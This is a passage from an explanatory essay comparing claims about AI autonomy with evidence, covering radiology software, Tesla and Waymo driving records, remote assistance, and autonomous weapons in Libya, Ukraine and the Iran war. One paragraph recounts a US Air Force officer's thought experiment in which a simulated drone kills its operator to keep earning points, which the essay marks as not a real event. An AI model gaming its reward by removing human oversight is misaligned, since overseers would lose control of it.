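The evidence behind the certificate is less direct. Vara points to PRAIM, a German study published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. It covered 463,094 women at 12 sites, and radiologists used AI support for 260,739 of them. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. However, as The Next Web points out, PRAIM tested AI-supported double reading, and the radiologists chose when to use the software. Because a radiologist can catch a cancer that the program overlooks, the combined result can't show how many cancers the program would have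 cleared as normal by itself.

Vara had already cited PRAIM, a study of pairs of radiologists working with AI, for an earlier certificate that let the software act as an independent second reader alongside one radiologist. The company has now also used the study to support a product that, for some women, works without any radiologist.

The share of all cancers that a program misses is a more useful figure than the accuracy of its "normal" reports. In MASAI's AI group, about eight in 1,000 women had a cancer that was found at screening or before the next round, so a program that cleared mammograms at random would still be right about more than 99% of those it cleared.

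Vara says the certification rested on its monitoring system, which tracks each site's equipment, recall rate and cancer detection rate. If these move outside set limits, radiologists go back to reading everything. Such monitoring can quickly catch a faulty scanner, but a small loss of accuracy would take much longer to notice. A site that screens 2,000 women a month and normally finds six cancers per 1,000 would expect 12 cancers a month, or 400 in nearly three years. If the software missed one in ten of these, the site would find 360. Chance alone typically moves such a count by about 20 (the square root of 400), so even after nearly three years the shortfall of 40 would only be starting to stand out.

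Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt the system immediately, since they can do so only if national guidelines allow it. The certificate gives the people who write those guidelines a product to consider. The European Union's AI Act will also require human oversight of such devices, but only from August 2028.

### Approvals and proposals in the United States

The FDA does not appear to have cleared any radiology software to report scans without a clinician. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) lists 86 AI devices that the agency authorised between April and June, 59 of them in radiology. Its descriptions of the radiology devices typically end with a clinician reviewing the result.

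Two products that draft whole reports have received the FDA's breakthrough designation, which gives a developer closer contact with the agency and faster review, but not permission to sell the product. Cognita's product was reportedly the first generative AI in radiology to receive it (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*). Preliminary data suggested that it made the interpretation of chest X-rays 18% more efficient. Aidoc's First Read, which produces preliminary text for chest X-rays, received the designation by June, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026).

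The agency has also refused to loosen its rules for simpler tools. On 1 April 2026 it rejected a petition from Harrison.ai to exempt, under certain conditions, four types of radiology software that assist a human reader from review before sale. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that the company had argued that radiologists could readily notice when changes to such software made it less safe or effective. The FDA disagreed, noting that a doctor often can't tell a true alarm on a mammogram from a false one without a biopsy. Experiments have also shown that wrong advice from AI can mislead experienced readers. The FDA's argument is stronger still for software whose reports nobody checks.

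Claims about replacement have continued. In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, the head of New York's public hospital system, said, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". In the same sentence he made this conditional on overcoming regulation, and Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready* included that condition in its opening sentence. According to Nurse.org's *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now*, Katz meant that AI would do the first reads of mammograms and X-rays, and radiologists called his comments "dangerous" and "naive".

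MASAI and Dembrower's study lend some support to Katz's proposal for mammograms, as both suggest that screening programmes could use fewer human readings. The evidence for X-rays in general is thinner. Even for mammograms, Katz goes from fewer readings to fewer staff when he refers to "a great deal of radiologists", but radiologists also interpret other scans, advise colleagues and carry out procedures.

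### What happened to the radiologists

The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than the year before. In May 2026 there were 7,469 job postings, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

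Some hospitals have expanded their radiology staff much faster. The Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The article also cites an American College of Radiology forecast that the national supply will grow by 26% over the next 30 years. The Mayo figure appears often in such articles, but the national increase of 10% is a better guide to the profession.

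The shortage has several causes. Americans are older and more of them have health insurance, so doctors order more scans. AI has added to demand by making imaging faster and cheaper. Herpfer also argues that when software takes over part of a complex job, people spend more time on the other parts. For radiologists, those include consulting with other doctors and monitoring patients, and some also treat blood vessels or tumours, guided by live images.

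Payment rules also protect radiologists' jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that let software report scans alone would lose that income, however accurate the software was. Employment figures are therefore weak evidence about how well AI reads scans, though they are good evidence against the forecast that radiologists would lose their jobs.

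### Was the forecast wrong or early?

Hinton thinks his prediction was early. The evidence partly supports him if the prediction was only about reading images. The five-year deadline passed in 2021, just as MASAI was beginning. By the ten-year deadline in late 2026, software had matched two radiologists on screening mammograms in one Swedish study, and European regulators had let programs clear some normal scans on their own. This is substantial progress towards the prediction, but it falls short of outperforming radiologists across the specialty.

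The advice to stop training radiologists was wrong, even if the prediction behind it was only early. Radiology training in the United States often takes five or six years, so doctors who began in 2016 finished around 2021 or 2022, when hospitals needed them. If medical schools and hospitals had followed the advice, the present shortage would be far worse. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that exaggerated talk of replacement may still be discouraging medical students from entering the field.

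The next ten years may differ from the last ten, because most of the evidence so far concerns programs that look for particular diseases on particular images, whereas the products from Cognita and Aidoc also draft the report. Herpfer expects the job to survive until AI can do all of its tasks. But a hospital could need fewer radiologists well before then if software cut the time each scan takes faster than the demand for scans grew.

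## Self-driving cars: what the names promised and what the cars do

Automated cars, like radiology software, mostly assist a person, but some work alone. Millions of people own cars that steer and brake while the driver supervises, and in several American cities anyone can order a driverless taxi. Tesla spent years selling supervised cars under names that suggested they needed no supervision. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has carried the public without drivers since 2020. Tesla now runs driverless taxis too, so the common retort that Teslas can't drive themselves is also too broad.

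### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla has used the name Autopilot since 2014 and Full Self-Driving (FSD) since 2016. According to the company's own description, as summarised in Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*, Autopilot matches the speed of traffic and helps to steer within a marked lane, and FSD also responds to stop signs and traffic lights. Both are driver assistance, Level 2 on the driving automation scale, so the driver has to watch the road throughout.

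The names therefore understate how much the human has to do. "Autopilot" is defensible up to a point, because airline pilots also supervise their autopilots, but "Full Self-Driving" is much harder to defend.

Tesla's advertising was more explicit than the names. From May 2021 the company wrote on its website that the system was designed to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers in the state, quotes this claim in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) and objects that cars with these features could not drive autonomously when the advertisements appeared, and still couldn't in 2025.

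Tesla also published disclaimers. *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, notes that Tesla's website describes FSD as working under a driver's supervision and adds that the features now available still need a person to monitor them. The disclaimer and the advertisement are technically compatible, since Tesla could design a system to eventually need no driver and sell it while it still needs one. But a buyer would have to notice the word "designed" to see this, and the disclaimer doesn't appear when people repeat the name elsewhere.

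### The California case

The DMV began investigating in 2021 and filed accusations against Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences in November 2023. Tesla then replaced the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", but kept contesting the case. According to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading ‘Autopilot’ marketing*, the company argued that the DMV had known about both names for years. Electrek, an electric-car news site openly critical of Tesla's marketing, calls this defence brazen. Tesla's argument is a fair complaint about a slow regulator, but it has no bearing on whether the names misled anyone.

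An administrative law judge held a five-day hearing in July 2025 and proposed a decision on 20 November. The judge concluded that Tesla's use of both terms was misleading and broke state law. In a passage quoted by Electrek, the judge wrote that Tesla's naming followed a "long but unlawful tradition" of deceiving buyers through deliberate vagueness. The judge proposed suspending both licences for 30 days.

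On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturer licence, so the company could keep building cars. It gave Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of the word "autopilot" before a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence would begin.

On 17 February 2026 the agency announced, in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), that Tesla had complied and stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, so neither suspension took effect. In January Tesla had gone further than the order required by discontinuing Autopilot as a separate product throughout the United States and Canada. Electrek suspects a commercial motive, because the change pushed owners towards FSD, which Tesla was about to sell only by subscription, at $99 a month.

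The case was therefore a partial correction. "Autopilot" disappeared from the marketing, but "Full Self-Driving" survived with "(Supervised)" after it.

### Two lawsuits with different outcomes

On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida. In 2019, a Model S with Autopilot engaged had run through a junction there and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

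The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. The jurors evidently did not accept that a driver's duty to supervise relieves the manufacturer of all responsibility. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla called the verdict wrong and said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge declined to overturn the verdict.

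Buyers who said that Tesla had deceived them were less successful. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decertified their class action, so they could no longer sue as a group. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court did so because there was no proof that all the members had seen the same allegedly false statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website.

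The court did not decide whether the statement was true. Its ruling does not contradict the California decision, because the DMV's case concerned what Tesla had published, whereas the class action also depended on what each buyer had read. People hear claims about self-driving from many sources, including news reports, friends and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, so it is hard to prove that any one sentence misled thousands of people.

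### A new name in Europe

Also in October 2026, Tesla began calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites but kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on its American one. The company made the change to help win approval for the system in more European countries, according to *Tesla Drops ‘Self-Driving’ Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026), a Bloomberg article reprinted in Claims Journal.

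Dutch regulators had approved a more restricted version in April, stating that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving". Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, wanted to legalise the system quickly but considered the name "somewhat misleading", according to TechRadar's *Tesla forced to rename 'misleading' Full Self-Driving technology in the UK*. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, said that Tesla itself had offered to change the name. "Forced" in TechRadar's headline is therefore a little strong, although the company clearly had a reason to make the offer.

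The new name describes the driver's role accurately. The European and American versions differ in some functions but divide the work between car and driver in the same way, so the difference in names reflects what regulators would accept.

### Crashes and the federal investigations

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes involving driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). It is also conducting two investigations into FSD itself.

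In October 2025 the agency began a preliminary evaluation of 2.88 million cars after 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights or changing into oncoming lanes. The reports included 14 crashes, which injured 23 people, according to Xinhua. In six of the crashes, a car using FSD entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle.

The other inquiry, about poor visibility, began in October 2024 with four crashes and is further advanced. By July 2026 it had become an engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (快科技, 2026), a Chinese article based on Electrek's reporting, reports that the analysis covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In these crashes, glare, fog or dust had impaired the cameras. NHTSA demanded an internal Tesla document titled "Radar saves us" because Tesla removed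 the forward radar from two of its models in 2021 and has relied on cameras since.

The same request lists 15 marketing statements by Tesla and Musk, including one that FSD can drive through a blizzard. The agency wants to know whether the statements implied more automation than the system provides. A safety regulator is treating exaggerated claims as a possible part of a safety problem. It also asked why Tesla changed a warning about reduced FSD performance from red to yellow and removed its sound in 2024.

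Crash counts can also make driver assistance look more dangerous than it is. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports a record 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. Without the number of miles driven with the system on, we can't tell whether it became more dangerous or drivers used it more. The federal reporting rule also covers crashes in which the automation was on at any time in the last 30 seconds, so the driver may have taken over before the impact. In July 2026, accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board confirmed that a driver had overridden FSD in one fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). The finding supports Tesla's account of that crash, but we can infer little from it about the others.

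### Tesla's taxis

Tesla opened its taxi service in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Y cars and an employee in each. On 20 August 2026, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the cars in Austin, Texas, appeared to be running without supervision. Two weeks later the company added the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. On 2 November, Fort Worth became the seventh city with no Tesla staff in the cars, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). The others are Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa.

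These taxis do what the old advertisements described, within the areas where Tesla offers the service. Owners of the cars Tesla sells to the public still have to supervise them, even though a private Model Y may look the same as one in the taxi fleet. Anyone who rides in a taxi with nobody in the front seats and concludes that their own Tesla needs no attention is making a dangerous mistake.

Tesla's mileage figures show how one word can change a claim. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reports that on 3 September the company announced more than a million "unsupervised" miles, up from 380,000 in late July. On 2 December it announced more than 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that this total may include miles with a supervisor on board, or even tests before the paid service began.

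The 10 million miles could all have been unsupervised, or mostly supervised, and arithmetic doesn't settle which. If all were unsupervised, the taxis drove about 9 million of them in the 90 days after 3 September, or 100,000 a day. That is about six times their average daily rate in August, but the fleet has grown to more than 1,300 vehicles by one crowd-sourced count, so each would need to drive only about 77 miles a day, which is easy for a taxi. Tesla could resolve this by publishing supervised and unsupervised miles separately.

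US regulators are examining the taxis as well. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) is an NHTSA audit of how Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards, and whether Tesla had decided that some standards don't apply to a car without manual controls. In October the agency began evaluating a petition alleging that the taxis speed in school zones. *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports, three of them from social media, and no crashes.

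### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has far more evidence for its claim. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In September they completed about 1.53 million rides in California, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

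Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. It takes the human rates from police records and mileage data for the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. For crashes with any injury, it raises the human rate to allow for the roughly 32% that drivers never report to the police.

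| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury in a collision at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear collision | 169 | 88 | 48% |

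The 95% figure rests on only three serious crashes. If such crashes occur at random, a count of three is compatible with a true average from about 0.6 to 8.8. Compared with 58, that is a reduction of between 85% and 99%, so the uncertainty hardly weakens the conclusion. Waymo's mileage is too low for a precise comparison of deaths alone, because Americans die in crashes at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, which would mean only about three deaths over Waymo's whole mileage.

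A company's analysis of its own product needs checking, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has done much of this checking. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it announced that Waymo's taxis had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, explain how they calculated this figure.

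The main difficulty is that drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, whereas until 2025 federal rules required companies to report even a car scraping its underside on a driveway. The researchers started with 1,692 records from several companies, covering July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents off public roads, incidents with a human driving and events that were not really crashes, which left 736. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted any crash that opened an airbag, but not one in which a driver complained of pain and then left the scene.

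Only 22% of the 736 crashes passed this test. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The researchers acknowledge that their judgments were subjective, but they would have had to count about 203 Waymo crashes instead of 64 for the two rates to be equal.

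The IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure of 82%. The agreement is reassuring, but the two analyses are not fully independent, because the researchers had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash reports the company had filed.

The results for individual cities agree less well. In San Francisco, the IIHS found 35% fewer reportable crashes than for human drivers, while Waymo's analysis found 90% fewer injury crashes. The two measures cover different kinds of crash and different years, but part of the gap probably comes from how each analysis estimates the human crash rate. Waymo adjusts for the dense districts where it drives most and where people also crash more. The IIHS used averages for the whole urban area, which would make Waymo look worse than it is. In Austin, the IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than human drivers', based on a small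 number of miles. Waymo, which had driven 21 million miles there by June 2026, reports 84% fewer injury crashes.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out two further limits. Neither analysis covers freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, so the results don't apply to the freeway rides Waymo has since introduced. Waymo's taxis also often drive empty, so there are fewer people in them who could be injured in a crash.

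Empty cars can explain only part of the reduction in injuries. Hubbard found that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California had no passenger. In the worst case, where this was true everywhere and every injury crash happened with a passenger on board, Waymo's rate would be 1.34 per million occupied miles. That is double the published rate of 0.67 but still 64% below the human rate of 3.77. Empty cars also can't explain the 93% reduction in injuries to pedestrians.

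Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions. Teoh and colleagues found that the taxis rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers do, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Many of the remaining crashes would therefore be hard to prevent by improving how Waymo's software drives.

The benchmark is the average of all human driving, including by people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That is the right benchmark for judging how Waymo affects road safety in a city. It does not show how the taxis compare with a sober, attentive driver in a new car, and Waymo says the mileage data for that comparison do not exist. A good average also does not rule out serious mistakes. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

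Nobody can yet make a comparison of this quality for Tesla's taxis, because companies other than Waymo publish little or no mileage, according to the IIHS. Even if all of Tesla's 10 million miles were driverless, they would be too few for a reliable comparison of serious crashes. By Waymo's benchmark, average drivers would have about two serious crashes over that distance, and about 12% of the time they would have none (e^−2.1 ≈ 0.12). A record of no serious crashes would therefore not be strong evidence that the taxis are safer than average drivers. The same mileage would be enough to compare ordinary injury crashes, since average drivers would have nearly 40.

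### What remote assistance staff do

Waymo's taxis have no driver, but remote workers can assist them. When the software can't interpret a situation with enough confidence, such as whether a row of cones has closed a lane, the car sends a question to a remote worker, who looks at the camera images and answers or suggests a path. The software takes the response into account and continues to steer and brake the car.

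Remote assistance differs from teleoperation in what happens if the connection fails. A teleoperated car would lose its driver, much as the humanoid robots in San Diego would have lost their surgeon. A car with remote assistance can still detect the road and brake for a pedestrian, though it may have to stop and wait if it is stuck.

Waymo also has too few remote workers to steer its cars continuously. In February 2026 it told the US senator Ed Markey that about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty at any one time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one worker for every 43 cars. Even if only a third of the cars were on the road, each worker would have had about 14 to look after.

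The service does depend on these people, however, as a power cut in San Francisco showed on 20 December 2025. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent staff a request for confirmation first. With lights out across much of the city, the requests came in faster than staff could answer. Some cars stopped in the road and held up traffic, and Waymo suspended the service. The company said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The shortage of helpers mainly left cars standing still, which is a serious fault in a taxi service but a different problem from cars losing control.

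### Cruise and the figures that would settle the question

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, shows how badly a claim of autonomy can lose credibility when the public learns about remote help from a source other than the company. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. California suspended the company's permits later that month.

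In November the *New York Times* reported that Cruise employed about 1.5 operations workers per car and that staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Many readers concluded that people had been driving the cars. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied that the cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. The company told CNBC that a car sent a request for help every four to five miles, often before it was clear that help was needed, and that one remote assistant covered 15 to 20 cars.

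Needing help "every few miles" and needing it "3% of the time" can describe the same service. A car averaging 12 miles an hour takes about 22 minutes to cover 4.5 miles, and 3% of that is about 40 seconds. The dependence sounds constant or negligible depending on which figure is quoted. The ratio of 1.5 workers per car was even easier to misread, because it included people who did other work, such as maintaining the fleet.

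The reports came weeks after the crash, so nobody can tell how much damage each did. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. Cruise had correctly claimed that its cars drove without a driver, but it had told the public little about how often the cars needed advice.

Federal crash records can't fill this gap. Teoh and colleagues note that the reporting form has a single category for a remote person, whether that person was steering the car or only advising it. All the driverless Cruise crashes in their data fell into this category and all of Waymo's into "none", although both companies used remote assistance. A few other figures would show how much a service relies on its staff:

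- how many requests for help the cars make per 1,000 driverless miles, and how many they make while moving
- how often the answer changes what the car was going to do, instead of confirming it
- what the cars do when nobody answers in time, and how often that blocks traffic or leads to a crash
- how often someone moves a car by remote control or goes out to drive it away

A few requests whose answers each prevented a collision would be more worrying than many whose answers nearly all confirmed the car's own plan. Companies don't have to report even their driverless mileage to the federal government, so for now the public can calculate the rate of requests only for companies that choose to publish the data.

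## Autonomous weapons: the Libyan drone report and later claims

Armies publish even less about how their weapons work in combat than taxi companies publish about how often their cars need help. In 2021, news outlets in many countries reported that a drone in Libya might have hunted down soldiers without an order from anyone. Some stated this as fact and added that the drone had killed people. The story came from a short passage in a United Nations report, which doesn't state that the drone chose its own targets in any particular attack or that it killed anyone.

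### What the UN Panel wrote

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) investigated breaches of the arms embargo. Its 548-page report covers the end of the civil war between the government in Tripoli and the forces of Khalifa Haftar. The drone in the report is the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM. It carries an explosive charge and dives at its target, either under an operator's control or steering itself using its camera.

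The Panel wrote that after the government's troops broke out of Tripoli in 2020, Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It added that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with their operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

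The first sentence puts remotely piloted aircraft and autonomous weapons in one list, so it doesn't attribute any attack to the Kargu-2. The second, which has no footnote, describes how the weapons were programmed, but a drone that can work without a connection may still have one. The passage doesn't give a location or the number of drones. News reports such as Connecticut Public's *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own* (2021) dated the drone's use to March 2020, but the passage gives March only as the month the government announced its offensive. The Panel's table of illegal arms deliveries lists the Kargu-2 as identified on 27 May.

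The passage doesn't mention anyone killed or wounded by the drone either. Its phrase "significant casualties" has misled even careful readers. James Vincent of The Verge, in an otherwise sceptical article reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, took it to mean casualties among Haftar's forces. The Panel was referring to those forces' Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems.

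### How the headlines filled the gaps

The analyst Zachary Kallenborn and the journalist David Hambling were the first to report on the passage, according to UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*. Kallenborn wrote that "If anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be a historic first, as quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’*. His cautious wording left open whether anyone had died and whether the drone had acted by itself.

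Some outlets kept it uncertain both whether the drone had acted on its own and whether it had killed anyone. The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) noted that the Panel had not said whether there were casualties. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) also said it was unclear whether anyone had died, but added that the UN experts implied deaths were likely. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* put the killing in its headline, qualified by "may". Military Africa (2021) stated without qualification that the drone had acted on its own and killed a human target.

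By 2022 the story had new details. Editorji's *This military drone with AI attacks enemies without operator's command* described an attack on a single soldier by a Kargu in "highly efficient autonomous mode", a phrase it took from a Bulgarian military website quoting a UN document. The closest words in the Panel's passage are "a highly effective combination", which refers to piloted drones and autonomous weapons used together against air defences.

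On the five-part check, these versions made inflated claims about the outcome and the human role. They described the setting accurately, since this was a real war.

STM's general manager, Ozgur Guleryuz, denied the reports. According to the EurAsian Times, Guleryuz said that the company used autonomous technology only for navigation and for telling people, animals and vehicles apart. On autonomous attack, Guleryuz said, "we are not there yet". STM's marketing sounded more ambitious, advertising machine-learning software on board the drone that could respond to moving targets, including people. The two statements are compatible if a person approves every attack, but the advertisement doesn't mention such approval. STM had a reason to advertise autonomy, because it attracts buyers. Guleryuz said in 2022 that at least 20 countries were interested in the Kargu. The company also had good reason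 to play autonomy down, because its drone appeared in a UN report on embargo violations.

Independent analysts disagreed about how much to infer from the report. Kallenborn told The Verge that it "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald, who lectures on war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but said, "we don't necessarily know if it was". McDonald noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, so it is hard to attribute any death to one weapon. Kallenborn observed that a Kargu-2 looks the same in either mode, so wreckage wouldn't show which mode was used. An investigator would need the drone's software records or the testimony of the people who launched it.

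Whether it would have been the first such attack depends on the definition. The Israeli Harpy, developed in the 1980s, can circle for up to nine hours and dive at any air-defence radar it detects, without anyone choosing the individual target. The Panel's list of weapons delivered to the Tripoli side includes a Harpy, identified seven weeks before the Kargu-2. A weapon that picked out people from camera images would have been new. This may have happened in Libya, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

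### Later claims from insiders

In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's head of AI testing, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. He said the drone killed its operator, who had kept it from earning points by refusing permission for some attacks. News outlets reported this as the result of a real simulation. The Air Force denied running one, and Hamilton then explained that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment. It illustrates a serious problem, that a system rewarded for one thing may remove whatever stands in its way, but it was not evidence that any drone had done so, even in simulation. Checking the headlines against Hamilton's talk would not have exposed the error, because the error was in the talk itself.

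A claim from Ukraine is more specific than the UN Panel's claim about Libya, because it gives a number of drones and a number of deaths. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarises a *New Scientist* report that ten drones flew towards the front near Bakhmut about two years earlier with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that two Russian soldiers died. The journal wrote that a Ukrainian manufacturer had "confirmed" this. Two months later, Small Wars Journal (2026) traced the claim to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it, and its official position is that it doesn't field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Kokhanovskyy may well be right, but he works in the drone industry, so his account isn't independent confirmation.

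### Autonomous functions in use in Ukraine

Although these reports are in doubt, drones that operate without a constant live link to a person have become fairly common in Ukraine, according to the same journal article. Radio jamming is the main reason. A pilot can select a target on the video screen and let software keep the drone on course for the last stretch, where the signal often fails. The pilot still chooses the target but can't always call off the attack.

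In June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with drones hidden in lorries. The service said that some drones lost their signal and used AI to complete the mission along a route planned in advance. The same month, Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, whose onboard computer let it search for and select targets by itself. Both accounts come from one side in the war, but they are more informative than the Libyan passage because they specify which function the machine performed.

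A Ukrainian developer named Matviyuk told Air Force Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged.

### Maven and the war on Iran

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, attracted the most attention of any software in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. It combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports in a single program, but doesn't fly or fire anything. It can suggest targets, help staff rank them and work out the fuel and munitions needed, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). With Maven, planning that used to take hours or days takes minutes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials confirmed the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets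 and help choose weapons.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't measure how much human attention each target got, because many people worked in parallel and the military had listed some targets years before. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) says that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

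A report that AI supported targeting can easily turn into a claim that it chose the targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic and built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which Claude scanned and summarised documents. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The records are secret, so outsiders can't tell which description is most accurate. The public accuracy figures are also old. Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven identified fewer than 30%. Newer versions may be much better.

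### The strike on the Minab school

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths, counted at least 157 deaths, including 123 children aged 13 or under. The school was on the site of a Revolutionary Guard compound that American forces were attacking.

The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November 2026, O'Connor reports. Independent investigators had submitted theirs in April to US Central Command, which ran the campaign, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. An official attributed the delay to the need to examine failures that went back years. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that in July members of Congress demanded publication.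 In October, Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections.

Everything known about the AI's role therefore comes from leaks and from people with general experience of targeting. The *Washington Post* interviewed more than a dozen people, all anonymously, for a March report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

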